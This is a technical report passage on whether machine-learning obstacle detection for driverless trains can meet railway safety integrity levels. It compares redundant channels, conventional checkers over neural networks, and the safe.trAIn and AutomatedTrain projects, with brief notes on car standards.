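The independence of the channels matters far more than the other assumptions. Gleirscher and colleagues found that a module's failure probability is effectively the product of its two channels' error probabilities, while sensor and voter faults hardly matter. If every channel missed 8% of obstacles instead of 4%, the hazard rate would rise 64-fold to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within SIL 3. A small share of common errors does much more damage:

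| Share of a channel's misses common to all six | All six miss one obstacle in | Hazard rate per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Below the SIL 4 range |
| 0.001% | 2.5 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

To meet SIL 3, the six channels can share no more than about three in 100,000 of their misses. The limit for SIL 4 is about three in a million.

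Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel in a module to detect when fog, snow or sand spoils the images and to report a failure, so that the train stops. They also propose testing whether the two image-processing methods are independent, by identifying the pixels that led each channel to its result and applying a standard statistical test for dependence. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The report contains no result of this test for a railway detector.

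Even a favourable result would be weak evidence for the hazard rate. Two channels may use different pixels when they succeed, but a man in a dark coat against a dark embankment can have too little contrast for either to detect. The proposed test also compares only the two channels within a module, while the calculation requires all six to be independent. A direct test at the SIL 3 limit would require about 2.5 million obstacles, each detected by at least one of the six channels.

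Using different kinds of sensor should reduce shared errors. Darkness impairs a camera but not a radar or a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Peleska and colleagues treat a camera and a radar as independent from the outset, but give no measurements of how often both miss the same obstacle. Some causes of error would affect every sensor, such as a signal post that hides a person. Others could come from development. If people label the radar and lidar data by looking at the camera images, anyone they overlook there will be unlabelled in all three training sets.

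Peleska and colleagues consider such a freight train certifiable today, but not under the European railway standards alone. They say that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and that a network's errors are systematic. They therefore add ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that sets no numerical requirements tied to SILs. Under IEC 61508, the N+1 rule would still apply, so six channels whose lowest capability is SC 1 could claim only SC 2, whatever their calculated failure rate.

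## Putting a conventional SIL 4 checker over a machine-learning component

Adding a trained network to a conventional channel does not raise the systematic capability a developer can claim for the pair, so the developer can leave the network out of the safety claim. The network proposes an action, and a conventionally developed checker either accepts it or forces the safe state, which for a train usually means braking. The SIL claim for the function then rests on the checker, the sensors it reads and the brakes it applies, and the network does not need a SIL.

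Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove a slow, simple sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange items, never to add, delete or change them. A short check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does. The approach works because checking that a list is sorted is much simpler than sorting it.

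### Conditions for relying on the checker

The arrangement supports a SIL 4 claim only if the checker meets four conditions:

- It receives trustworthy inputs.
- It is independent of the network.
- It rejects every dangerous output.
- It acts while there is still time to reach the safe state.

If the checker gets obstacle locations from the network, it repeats the network's mistakes. It needs its own sensor, or sensor data that the network cannot alter. Independence means that a fault in the network's software cannot corrupt or bypass the checker. Canadian nuclear regulators require complete separation between a power plant's safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

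*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the other two conditions formally. Let S(x) be the set of actions that are safe in state x. The first condition is that any action the checker accepts in state x must be in S(x). The second is that there must be a fallback action that is safe now and leads to a state in which a safe fallback is again available. The system always carries out either an accepted action or the fallback, so it always acts safely. The proof does not use the network's error rate.

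For a train, the fallback is to brake. Suppose it runs at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), slows by 0.7 m/s every second once the brakes grip, and takes two seconds from camera image to full braking. The distance it needs is

27.8 × 2 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 0.7) = 607 m

A checker that lets this train continue with only 580 m of clear track ahead has already failed, even if it orders braking a moment later. If the checker can verify at most 300 m of clear track, the train must not exceed 69 km/h.

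### Elektra and Simplex

Railway signalling has used a checker of this kind since the 1980s. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that Alcatel Austria began developing the Elektra interlocking in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. One software channel worked out the commands for points and signals. A second, known as a "safety bag", checked them against safety rules, such as never moving points under a train. The safety bag was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules written by specialists, and an early prototype had between 100 and 200 rules.

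Expert systems counted as artificial intelligence at the time, so in Elektra the AI was the checker. This may explain why Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes AI favourably as an aid to supervision. Braband and Schäbe quote the passage, which refers to AI "in diverse channels of a system", a description that fits a safety bag.

About 15 Elektra interlockings were in operation by 1995. In 2002 Alcatel delivered one with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria (Progressive Railroading, *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system*, 2002). Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* lists Elektra as approved to SIL 4. This is a good precedent for a rule-based checker in a SIL 4 system, but people had written both channels, and the safety concept relied on the differences between them. Nobody had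 to accept the checker as the only protection against an untrusted component.

The Simplex architecture comes closer to that. It has a high-performance controller that nobody needs to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

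The monitor only has to check whether the safe controller could still recover after a command. It does not have to determine whether the command is correct, which is often impossible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller can also be far less capable than the controller it replaces. On a railway, it may only need to be able to stop the train.

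### Checking what the network sees

A Simplex monitor needs to know the state of the system. Speed and position are easy to measure, but detecting a person on the track is the task the network is there to do. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) argues that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot be verifiable, sensitive to real dangers and tolerant of harmless situations all at once. For example, a monitor that treats snowflakes as obstacles makes the car brake repeatedly, while one that ignores all sparse reflections may miss a fallen branch. Telling snow from a branch takes complicated software that is hard to verify.

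One approach is to make the main controller justify each action to a monitor. The controller submits a certificate containing the proposed action, the sensor data that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of the data. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which data to submit but cannot invent any. The monitor only checks the certificate.

In their main example, a car uses lidar in snow. The controller removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then checks three things:

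- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed a set limit.

An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would contain at least one of the points, and that point would be too close. The controller cannot hide the obstacle by omitting its points, because that would leave too large a gap. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. When they made the controller discard the cables as snow, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification.

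The guarantee does not cover objects that fit between the lidar's beams. If the beams are 0.1° apart, neighbouring points are more than a metre apart at 607 m, the distance the train above needs to stop, so a standing person could fit between them.

The monitor must also reject old data. In a related experiment with camera images, the monitor accepted nothing older than 0.8 seconds and triggered a stop if no certificate arrived within that time. A train at 100 km/h travels 22 m in 0.8 seconds, and the developer has to add that to the stopping distance.

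### The track-free detector

CLEARSY has tried the method on a railway task in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presented the result at a UIC congress in Beijing in July 2025 and credited the idea to Jackson and colleagues. The system reports how far the track ahead is free:

1. A network receives an image from one front camera and proposes the path of the track.
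2. The checker looks for the edges of the rails in the image from a second camera, but only along the lines that the network proposed.
3. It tests whether the lines could be rails. They must be parallel, even in curves, and 1,435 mm apart (the standard gauge), and the path must not turn or slope more than a railway can.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the accepted path, or reports 0 if it accepts none.

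The network is a U-Net, a type commonly used to mark regions of an image. The developers trained it from scratch on 650 images from a train simulator game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. The safety argument does not rely on the network; if it did, this accuracy would be far too low. The second camera helps reveal camera faults, since the two views match only if both cameras work and point the right way.

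The central safety property is that the reported distance is always lower than the true free distance, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle. Henon divides this into properties that engineers can examine separately. An accepted path must really be free track, the distance formula must be right, the code must implement it correctly, and the computer must execute the code correctly.

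In a simple camera model with a focal length of f pixels, rails Z metres away appear f × 1.435 ÷ Z pixels apart. With f = 2,000, that is 9.6 pixels at 300 m. If the checker measures one pixel too few, it calculates a distance of 335 m and violates the safety property. It could prevent this by adding one pixel to every measurement, but if it then measures one pixel too many, it reports only 248 m. Henon mentions that the cameras had no zoom and were inaccurate at long range.

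*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes developing the checker with the B method and running it on a safety-grade computer. SIL 4 assessors know this kind of evidence from Paris line 14, but here it applies only to the checker. Lecomte calls the work ongoing and does not address the full certification process. Henon likewise calls the detector a proof of concept, not a product, and says a real system would combine several types of sensor.

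### Whether only a free track looks like this

The argument depends on Henon's claim that "nothing else than an actual free track" can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. The claim is plausible for a large obstacle, such as a lorry or another train, which hides the rails behind it, but it fails for a person.

Suppose a man 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands midway between the rails on straight, level track, and the camera is 3 m above the rails. The camera's lines of sight to nearby parts of the rails pass beside him, and those to distant parts pass over his head. A short calculation shows that none passes both low enough and close enough to the middle for him to block it, so both rails remain visible along their whole length, however far away he is. The same is true if he lies down between them.

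The checks Henon describes cover the rails but not the space between them, so the checker could accept this path and report a distance beyond the man. The rails would also stay visible if someone stood half a metre outside them, where most trains are wide enough to hit him, or if a branch hung high over the track.

The lines could also belong to the wrong track. On a double-track railway, the neighbouring track's rails are also 1,435 mm apart, and that track may be clear while the train's own is blocked. Henon acknowledges that extra details need settling where there are several tracks.

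False lane lines are another risk. Jackson and colleagues discuss a car that nearly drove into a concrete barrier, apparently because it mistook reflected sunlight for a lane marking. In an experiment, they raised one of two strips of tape above the floor, and the pair still looked like a plausible lane from the camera's position. Their monitor rejected the lane only because lidar data showed that one line was not on the ground, whereas a second camera near the first would capture much the same image.

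The B method would not reveal any of these problems, because the specification itself is wrong. The detector provides good evidence that a continuous pair of rails is visible, but that is not enough to conclude that the track is free. A better checker would have to examine the whole space the train will pass through, for example with a lidar certificate, and gaps at long range would then be a problem.

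*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) combines two safeguards in a simulated railway. Certified control looks for objects that the perception system reported wrongly, while a formal B model can detect some that it missed. Such a model can help detect a missed signal if it contains the signal's position, but it has no information about a person who has just climbed over a fence.

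### Tasks that are hard to check and systems that cannot stop

Henon says the method works best when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Finding a track in an image fits this description because the checker can follow two proposed lines instead of searching the whole image. Confirming that nobody is in danger is much harder. If a network reports a person, the checker can examine the relevant pixels, but no single part of an image shows that the track is empty, so the checker must account for the whole scene. Even a complete measurement of the present scene is not enough if a person beside the track may be about to step onto it.

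The method also needs an intermediate result to check. Some networks turn camera images directly into steering or braking commands, and Jackson and colleagues see no way to justify such a design with a logical safety case.

An aircraft in flight still needs a controller to fly it after the checker rejects a command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This works because engineers already had a well-understood way to fly the aircraft. If only a trained network can do the job, there is no conventional controller to fall back on.

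### False rejections

A checker that rejects every output keeps a train safe but also prevents it from running. Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off in a driving simulator, using a conventional lidar detector to supervise a network. When they placed an obstacle in the car's lane and made the network miss it, the car crashed in all ten runs without the checker and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car finished all ten runs without the checker but only one of ten with it.

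They raised this to seven by letting the checker use lane positions from the network. Their proof still covers a failure of the obstacle detector alone, but not one that coincides with wrong lane positions. A SIL 4 safety argument would then depend on a trained component again. CLEARSY's design avoids this by checking the proposed path before using it.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar conflict in 10,000 simulated scenarios with a robot arm working near a person. Each safeguard made the system safer, but together they sometimes intervened when the network would have finished the task safely. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable. An unnecessary stop can be more disruptive on a railway, where one train can block a line, than in a factory, where a paused robot delays one workplace.

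For a train, the cost depends on how often the checker rejects a good path and how many rejections it tolerates. Suppose it makes one check per second and errors are independent:

| Good paths rejected | Running time between stops if one rejection stops the train | If three in a row stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 1% | 100 seconds | 12 days |
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 32,000 years |

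The first row is roughly what to expect if the U-Net's 90% accuracy means that one image in ten yields no acceptable path. The excellent figures in the last column depend on rejections being independent, and real ones are not. If drifting snow covers a rail for ten seconds once every 20 hours of running, the train stops that often, whichever rule applies. At that rate, a railway with 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have almost 700 unnecessary stops a day.

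A train that keeps running after a rejection uses up track that the checker has already confirmed is free. If the checker last confirmed 800 m of free track and the train needs 607 m to stop, it can continue for 193 m, or about seven seconds, without a new confirmation. This is safe only if nobody steps onto the track in the meantime. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since it assumes obstacles do not move towards the vehicle.

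### Train protection over an AI driver

Supervising a neural network that drives the train is much easier than supervising one that monitors the track. ETCS receives the train's permitted distance and speed from trackside equipment, measures its actual speed and can apply the brakes whatever the driver does. If the network applied full power and never released it, ETCS would still stop the train within its permitted distance. The network therefore needs no SIL of its own for speed and distance.

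This does not cover everything a driver does, and Foreste and colleagues found too few documented barriers for some of the other functions. The existing barriers were designed for trains with drivers, so they had to reassess how well each would work without a driver. They also needed more information about coupling and uncoupling trains, and about how passengers would communicate in an emergency.

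Haxthausen and colleagues recommend keeping the conventional train protection functions strictly separate from the AI modules, so that the existing railway standards still suffice for certifying them. They list the dangers that arise if the AI modules fail, along with a safe reaction to each failure:

| Task of the AI module | Danger if it fails | Does train protection prevent it? | Safe reaction |
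|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting obstacles | Collision with people, animals or vehicles, possibly derailment | No | Emergency stop, then restricted operation |
| Reading trackside signals | Collision, or derailment after a missed speed restriction | Only where the line transmits the information to the train | Emergency stop, then restricted operation |
| Locating the train precisely in a station | Hitting the buffers, or stopping with doors beyond the platform | Not precisely enough | Slow down |
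| Watching passengers board and alight | Injury at the doors or platform edge | No | Keep the train in the station until staff have helped |

Each reaction requires the system to detect the failure. In this design, a voter compares a trained channel with a conventional one and reports a fault if they disagree for too long. If both channels fail to detect a person on the track, the voter reports no fault. ETCS does not brake either, because the train is within its permitted speed and distance.

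## Obstacle detection on driverless trains

Interlocking and train protection already reach SIL 4 without AI, so driverless trains need machine learning mainly to watch the track. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that conventional automation cannot yet detect obstacles reliably enough for driverless operation.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* explains the grades that railways use to describe automation. At Grade of Automation 2 (GoA 2), the train runs by itself between stops while a driver watches the track. At GoA 3 an attendant replaces the driver, and at GoA 4 the train needs no staff on board. Driverless metros such as Nuremberg's, which opened in 2008, run at the higher grades on tracks that the public can hardly enter. Rio Tinto has run ore trains without crews on a 1,500 km network in Australia since 2019. Regional trains in Europe run on busier lines, past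 villages, footpaths and level crossings.

### Which level the function needs

EU rules let a railway justify a new risk by following recognised rules, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. ATO-RISK, a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, worked out which of these methods suits each task of a driverless train. Braband, Schäbe and three colleagues wrote a paper about the project, published in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (Oetting and Milius, 2023).

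For a train entering a station slowly, the project could use the rules applied to the Nuremberg metro. These lead to SIL 1 and set a ball 30 cm across as the smallest object the system must detect. For people on the open track, the project found neither recognised rules nor a comparable system, so it had to estimate the risk.

The team first decided whom the system must protect. German law forbids trespassing on the railway, and the team treated that law as sufficient protection for trespassers and people attempting suicide. A train should still detect them as well as it can, but the required level is based only on the risk to others, including children, people with disabilities, track workers and anyone who slips down an embankment.

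This choice can change the target considerably. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours, and nine out of ten of these people are trespassers or suicidal. Under a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the system may miss one person in 10,000 if everyone counts, but one in 1,000 if trespassers and suicidal people are excluded. The detection task is the same in both cases, because a camera image does not show why someone is on the track.

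The team then used a German method that combines the type of accident with the barriers that might prevent it. It chose this partly qualitative method because Germany has too little data to calculate all the probabilities. Thomas and Conrad summarise the outcome as SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

None of these functions needs SIL 4, although a collision with a lorry could kill many passengers. One reason is that a failed detector does no harm until there is something to detect, whereas train protection supervises speed and distance throughout the journey. Conventional signalling also continues to keep trains apart. (The SILs that Foreste and colleagues derived for driverless operation don't settle the matter, because a separate part of their project deals with perception.)

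### The 1% target

The safe.trAIn project, which Siemens led from January 2022 to March 2025, set a different kind of target, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1%, which means the system may miss one obstacle in 100 (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*). The figure is based on ATO-RISK and further analysis. The project chose a probability per demand because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

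In IEC 61508's table for rarely used functions, 1% lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Railway standards use hourly rates, so the equivalent level depends on how often obstacles appear:

| A train meets an obstacle once in | Dangerous failures per hour at a PFD of 1% | Railway level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity, at the border with SIL 1 |
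| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1, at the border with SIL 2 |

If a train encounters one obstacle every 1,000 hours, the project's target is a thousand times more lenient than the SIL 4 limit. The target is also feasible to test, since about 300 representative encounters without a miss would support it at 95% confidence, compared with about 300,000 for the SIL 4 limit.

*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), TÜV Rheinland's final report on its part in safe.trAIn, explains why the project did not simply adopt ATO-RISK's results. ATO-RISK used a German method that is not well established in European standards. The method also gives credit for barriers that staff test periodically, an approach that suits equipment that can break but is of little use for a neural network, whose errors are systematic. The project preferred an event tree, a diagram that follows an incident through its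 possible outcomes.

Zeller equates the probability of failure on demand (PFD) with one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. If it detects 990 out of 1,000 obstacles, recall is 99% and the PFD is 1%. This is convenient for developers, who measure recall anyway, but the two are equal only if the test scenarios match the obstacles that trains meet. Recall also doesn't account for camera or brake failures. If the PFD limit for the whole safety function is 1% and the network alone misses 1% of obstacles, there is no allowance for failures in the other parts.

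### The driver as the standard of comparison

Zeller describes the aim as a system "overall as good as driver". To apply this standard, engineers need to know how often drivers fail, and the estimates differ enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Situation | Driver fails in |
|---|---|---|
| ATO-RISK, adapted German method | Obstacle clearly recognisable | 0.1% of cases |
| ATO-RISK, British railway method | Obstacle clearly recognisable | 0.3% to 0.9% |
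| ATO-RISK, British railway method | Unclear whether it is an obstacle | Up to 100% |
| Lahneche and colleagues (2024) | Collisions in good visibility | About 70% |

The first figure comes from a method that engineers normally use when they count a person as a safety barrier. The method deliberately overstates human error, which is cautious for that purpose but makes the target too easy when a machine has to match the driver. The ATO-RISK team therefore halved the original figure of 0.2%. The British method also accounts for how people perceive and react, and it raises the error rate for shift work, lack of supervision and the very short time available.

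Thomas and Conrad mention an assumed human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour and call approaches that lead to it simplistic. Oetting and Milius give a similar figure for a single action. The unit matters because if one obstacle appears every 1,000 hours, an error probability of 10⁻³ per obstacle means only 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

The last row is Thomas and Conrad's summary of a study of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues, who found that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. This is consistent with the low error rates above because a driver may react perfectly to a man 300 metres ahead and still hit him if the train needs 600 metres to stop.

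A target of "as good as a driver" could therefore mean missing one obstacle in 1,000 or failing to prevent most collisions. Based on the ATO-RISK figures, a detector that only just meets the 1% target would be slightly worse than a driver at noticing obvious obstacles, but it could be far better at noticing unclear ones. If the target covered every collision, no detector with the driver's view and the same brakes could meet it, because many people come into view too late for the train to stop. The target makes sense only if it is limited to encounters in which the train could still have stopped. Thomas and Conrad expect that better data on drivers and obstacles could allow substantially lower safety targets, if authorities and the public accept them. A German working group is preparing a specification on human performance for this purpose.

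### The safe.trAIn system and its safety argument

The design in Zeller's presentation uses cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and a digital map. One detector uses AI to look for objects, and another looks for them without AI. A third detector also uses AI and looks for people and large objects. A separate component finds the track. The system combines their results, determines whether an object is in the train's way, and monitors its own components as it runs.

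The project based its safety argument on five kinds of evidence, which were supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses. Röhrig's assessment and a paper by two Siemens researchers, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, show how far each one got:

| Part of the argument | Planned evidence | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | Show that each known concern about AI is under control | A demonstration for four concerns |
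| Redundancy | Different sensors, and detectors with and without AI | Separate, dissimilar paths, which the team considered but did not implement |
| Understanding | Show that the networks give right answers for the right reasons | An objective way to interpret the explanations |
| Testing | Tests with real and simulated data | Enough representative tests for a statistical conclusion |
| Monitoring | Detect unfamiliar objects during operation | Proof that the monitor is reliable |

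Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns and name methods for addressing 17 of them. They set aside one, that the meaning of "obstacle" could change over time, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four: differences between simulated and real data, unreliability in unusual cases, uncertainty in the network's results, and gradual changes in the data it receives. All four affect how well test results apply to real journeys, so they weaken the evidence for any measured failure rate.

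One experiment tested whether a network used the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" to recognise an obstacle. Both concepts received the same score, and Zeller infers that the network was responding to something the two kinds of image have in common. That could be the object blocking the rails, which would be reassuring, or merely the surroundings. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

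The monitor correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as unfamiliar, since neither was among the objects the team had defined for it. These few examples show that the idea can work, but a safety case would need to state what share of unfamiliar objects the monitor misses.

### What TÜV Rheinland concluded

Röhrig reports that in initial tests the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. He gives no measured PFD, and Zeller's presentation gives only the target, so outsiders cannot tell what share of obstacles the system missed. Röhrig also says it is unclear whether combining the components improved the whole system.

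He found the safety case unconvincing in many respects, including the choice of thresholds and the number of tests. Nobody had examined the software tools used to build the networks, although many are class T3 tools, which can introduce errors into the finished product. A shortage of test data had also delayed the project, so the assessment started late.

The partners added a section called "2½" to the usual safety report. In it, developers have to explain any dangerous errors they found in tests but could not remove from the network without causing others.

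Röhrig also expects assessors to do less checking against fixed rules and more judging of the particular application, which depends heavily on their own expertise. He thinks developers who use machine learning despite CENELEC's NR mark would miss many other requirements for activities and documents as well. They would have to justify all these departures and show for each application that their substitute measures are effective enough for the SIL.

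Röhrig nevertheless calls the method promising and says the partners would only need to apply it more thoroughly and precisely. That seems optimistic, because Zeller and Schnitzer were still looking for adequate methods to address some of the concerns. TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project and led the work on requirements for the safety case, so this was a trial assessment, not an independent certification. If anything, the criticism is more credible because TÜV Rheinland was so close to the project.

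The project also produced two German specifications, listed in DIN's *Safe.trAIn*. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 (March 2025) defines terms for AI on railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (May 2025) provides a common scheme for describing a train's ODD. VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) presents them as a basis for cooperation between manufacturers, operators and approval bodies. They should help an assessor check whether "light rain" means the same in the requirements and the test data. But they deal with vocabulary and operating conditions, so a developer still has to justify the permitted failure rate and the amount of testing separately. DIN planned to present both specifications to the European railway committee.

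### A thought experiment under UL 4600

In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues designed an autonomous train on paper and examined whether it could be certified under the American standard ANSI/UL 4600. The standard requires developers to identify the hazards that autonomy creates, define the operating conditions, and show how each step from sensing to braking keeps the risk acceptable.

This design, described earlier, uses a voter to compare a trained channel with a conventional one, so a neural network is never the only protection. If the autonomous functions fail, a person can take over remotely or on board.

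For the trained channel, they require test images that cover every kind of object found in the operating conditions. A good average result is not enough if the network regularly fails on one group, such as people in wheelchairs. The network must also identify objects for the right reason, so one that recognises a child only because of the doll in her arms should fail. They advise against letting the network learn in service.

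They conclude that freight trains, metro trains and trams of this design could be certified, but high-speed passenger trains could not. They knew of no experimental evidence for obstacle detection above 120 km/h. Braking distances help to explain the gap. The table assumes two seconds until the brakes grip and then a loss of 0.7 m/s every second, and a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels:

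| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Width of a person (0.5 m) in the image at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m | 9 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 860 m | 1.2 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,500 m | 0.7 pixels |
| 300 km/h | 5,100 m | 0.2 pixels |

A telephoto lens would enlarge the person in the image, but it cannot show someone who is around a curve or hidden by fog. A heavy freight train's braking rate may also be lower than the one used in the table.

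The conclusion depends on the two channels failing independently. Haxthausen and colleagues accept that they do if both are free of systematic errors. But every mistake a frozen network makes is systematic, so taken literally, this condition rules out any network that ever misses someone. They presumably mean errors that affect a whole group of people or situations. The developers would still have to demonstrate that there are no such errors, which safe.trAIn found so hard.

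UL 4600 also requires calculating the remaining risk, which they did not do. Gleirscher and colleagues later calculated a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for a freight train with more channels, again assuming independence. UL 4600 does not assign SILs, so even a successful evaluation would not make the detector SIL 3 or SIL 4.

Haxthausen and colleagues do not think a train that relied only on trained networks for perception could be certified. One reason is that railways have far fewer images than the car industry, so estimates of error rates are less trustworthy. Tagiew and Sastuba (*RailGoerl24*, 2025) counted only seven open railway data sets with labelled people from 2019 to 2023, all relatively small.

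### AutomatedTrain

AutomatedTrain, a German project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026, chose a much easier task than safe.trAIn. Its trains move between a depot and their first or last station, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. ETCS keeps other trains away, and the project excluded level crossings. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), by Deutsche Bahn's digital railway programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, states that the project planned no AI or machine learning in safety-relevant functions, in line with current standards.

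The project didn't need machine-learning components because the train doesn't have to identify objects. It compares the sensor data with a digital map of the infrastructure, to avoid mistaking a signal post for an obstacle, and treats every object on the track the same way. Depending on where the object is, the train sounds its horn or brakes. After an automatic stop, a person in the control centre decides how to proceed, because people can still judge the situation faster and more reliably.

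A train that stops for every object will sometimes stop for a plastic bag. In a depot this wastes a few minutes, but on a main line it would delay the trains behind. At 40 km/h the sensors also need a range of only about 110 metres, so success at that speed is little evidence that they can detect a person at 800 metres.

The partners presented their results in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026 (Railvolution, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, 2026) and at the InnoTrans trade fair that month. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a Siemens Mireo train drove itself from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, checking the track throughout. Bosch's detection system ran in shadow mode on a second train, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, observing the line without controlling the train.

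TÜV SÜD assessed the architecture and requirements, which come before the detailed design in the railway development process. The assessment gives later developers a sound starting point, but it does not cover how well the finished detector works. During development, one partner used AI to generate test cases, aiming to cut the testing effort by more than half. Engineers adapted the results by hand.

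### Approvals and certificates

In *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Siemens announced that the project had shown that driverless operation on open railways is feasible, and described approval of such technologies as a later step. The onboard platform, AVVO, performs some safety-critical functions, but Siemens does not give a SIL for it.

The Stuttgart train's permission to run on the public network predates its obstacle detector, so it is not an approval of the detector. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that the permission remained valid because the new equipment works only in the background. A driver controls the train, and it may not run driverless on the national network.

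The AutomatedTrain handbook also mentions an ASIL B certificate from exida, but it covers Red Hat's vehicle operating system, not obstacle detection.

As of Röhrig's September 2025 report, TÜV Rheinland knew of no obstacle detection system that completely replaces the driver. This is useful evidence because the company certifies railway equipment, but it does not rule out certificates for more limited systems, particularly outside Europe. For example, a system that only warns the driver could have a SIL for that function without being good enough to replace the driver.

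## What has been approved in cars, aircraft and machinery

Outside the railways, the limits on machine learning differ widely between industries. European aviation has a written limit, which for equipment on board an aircraft is DAL C, the middle level. The car industry has no such limit, but it has no agreed list of sufficient evidence either. In machinery, the usual scale stops at SIL 3, and one company has announced a SIL 1 certificate for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people.

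### Cars: malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's pedestrian detector, such as when a damaged memory chip corrupts the network's parameters. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as when the network misses a man in a dark coat although every part works as designed.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI:

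| Question | Where the developer finds the method |
|---|---|
| How dangerous is a failure, and which ASIL follows? | ISO 26262, applied to the whole vehicle |
| What if the hardware or software malfunctions? | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| What if the network works as trained and is still wrong? | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Is the remaining risk from the AI acceptable? | A safety argument written for the particular project |

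The new ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 does not apply there because the controller does not need to interpret the vehicle's surroundings.

Developers first turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI. They then treat each data set almost as a product, with its own requirements, design, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. After testing the network and analysing its errors, they keep collecting data from cars on the road, and they must re-examine the safety argument periodically. A separate clause of the document covers retraining and re-approval.

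ISO does not restrict the document to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so a developer could in principle use it for an ASIL D function. But ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for the process or the product, because applications vary and the technology changes quickly. CENELEC's railway software standard lists combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept. A car developer has no such list for a trained network, so two assessors could reasonably ask for different evidence for the same detector.

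### The Dongfeng certificate and ASIL D labels

TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800 on 27 August 2026. The certification covers the management processes at the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car maker. It does not cover a trained network, a vehicle function or a car, and TÜV Rheinland gives no ASIL.

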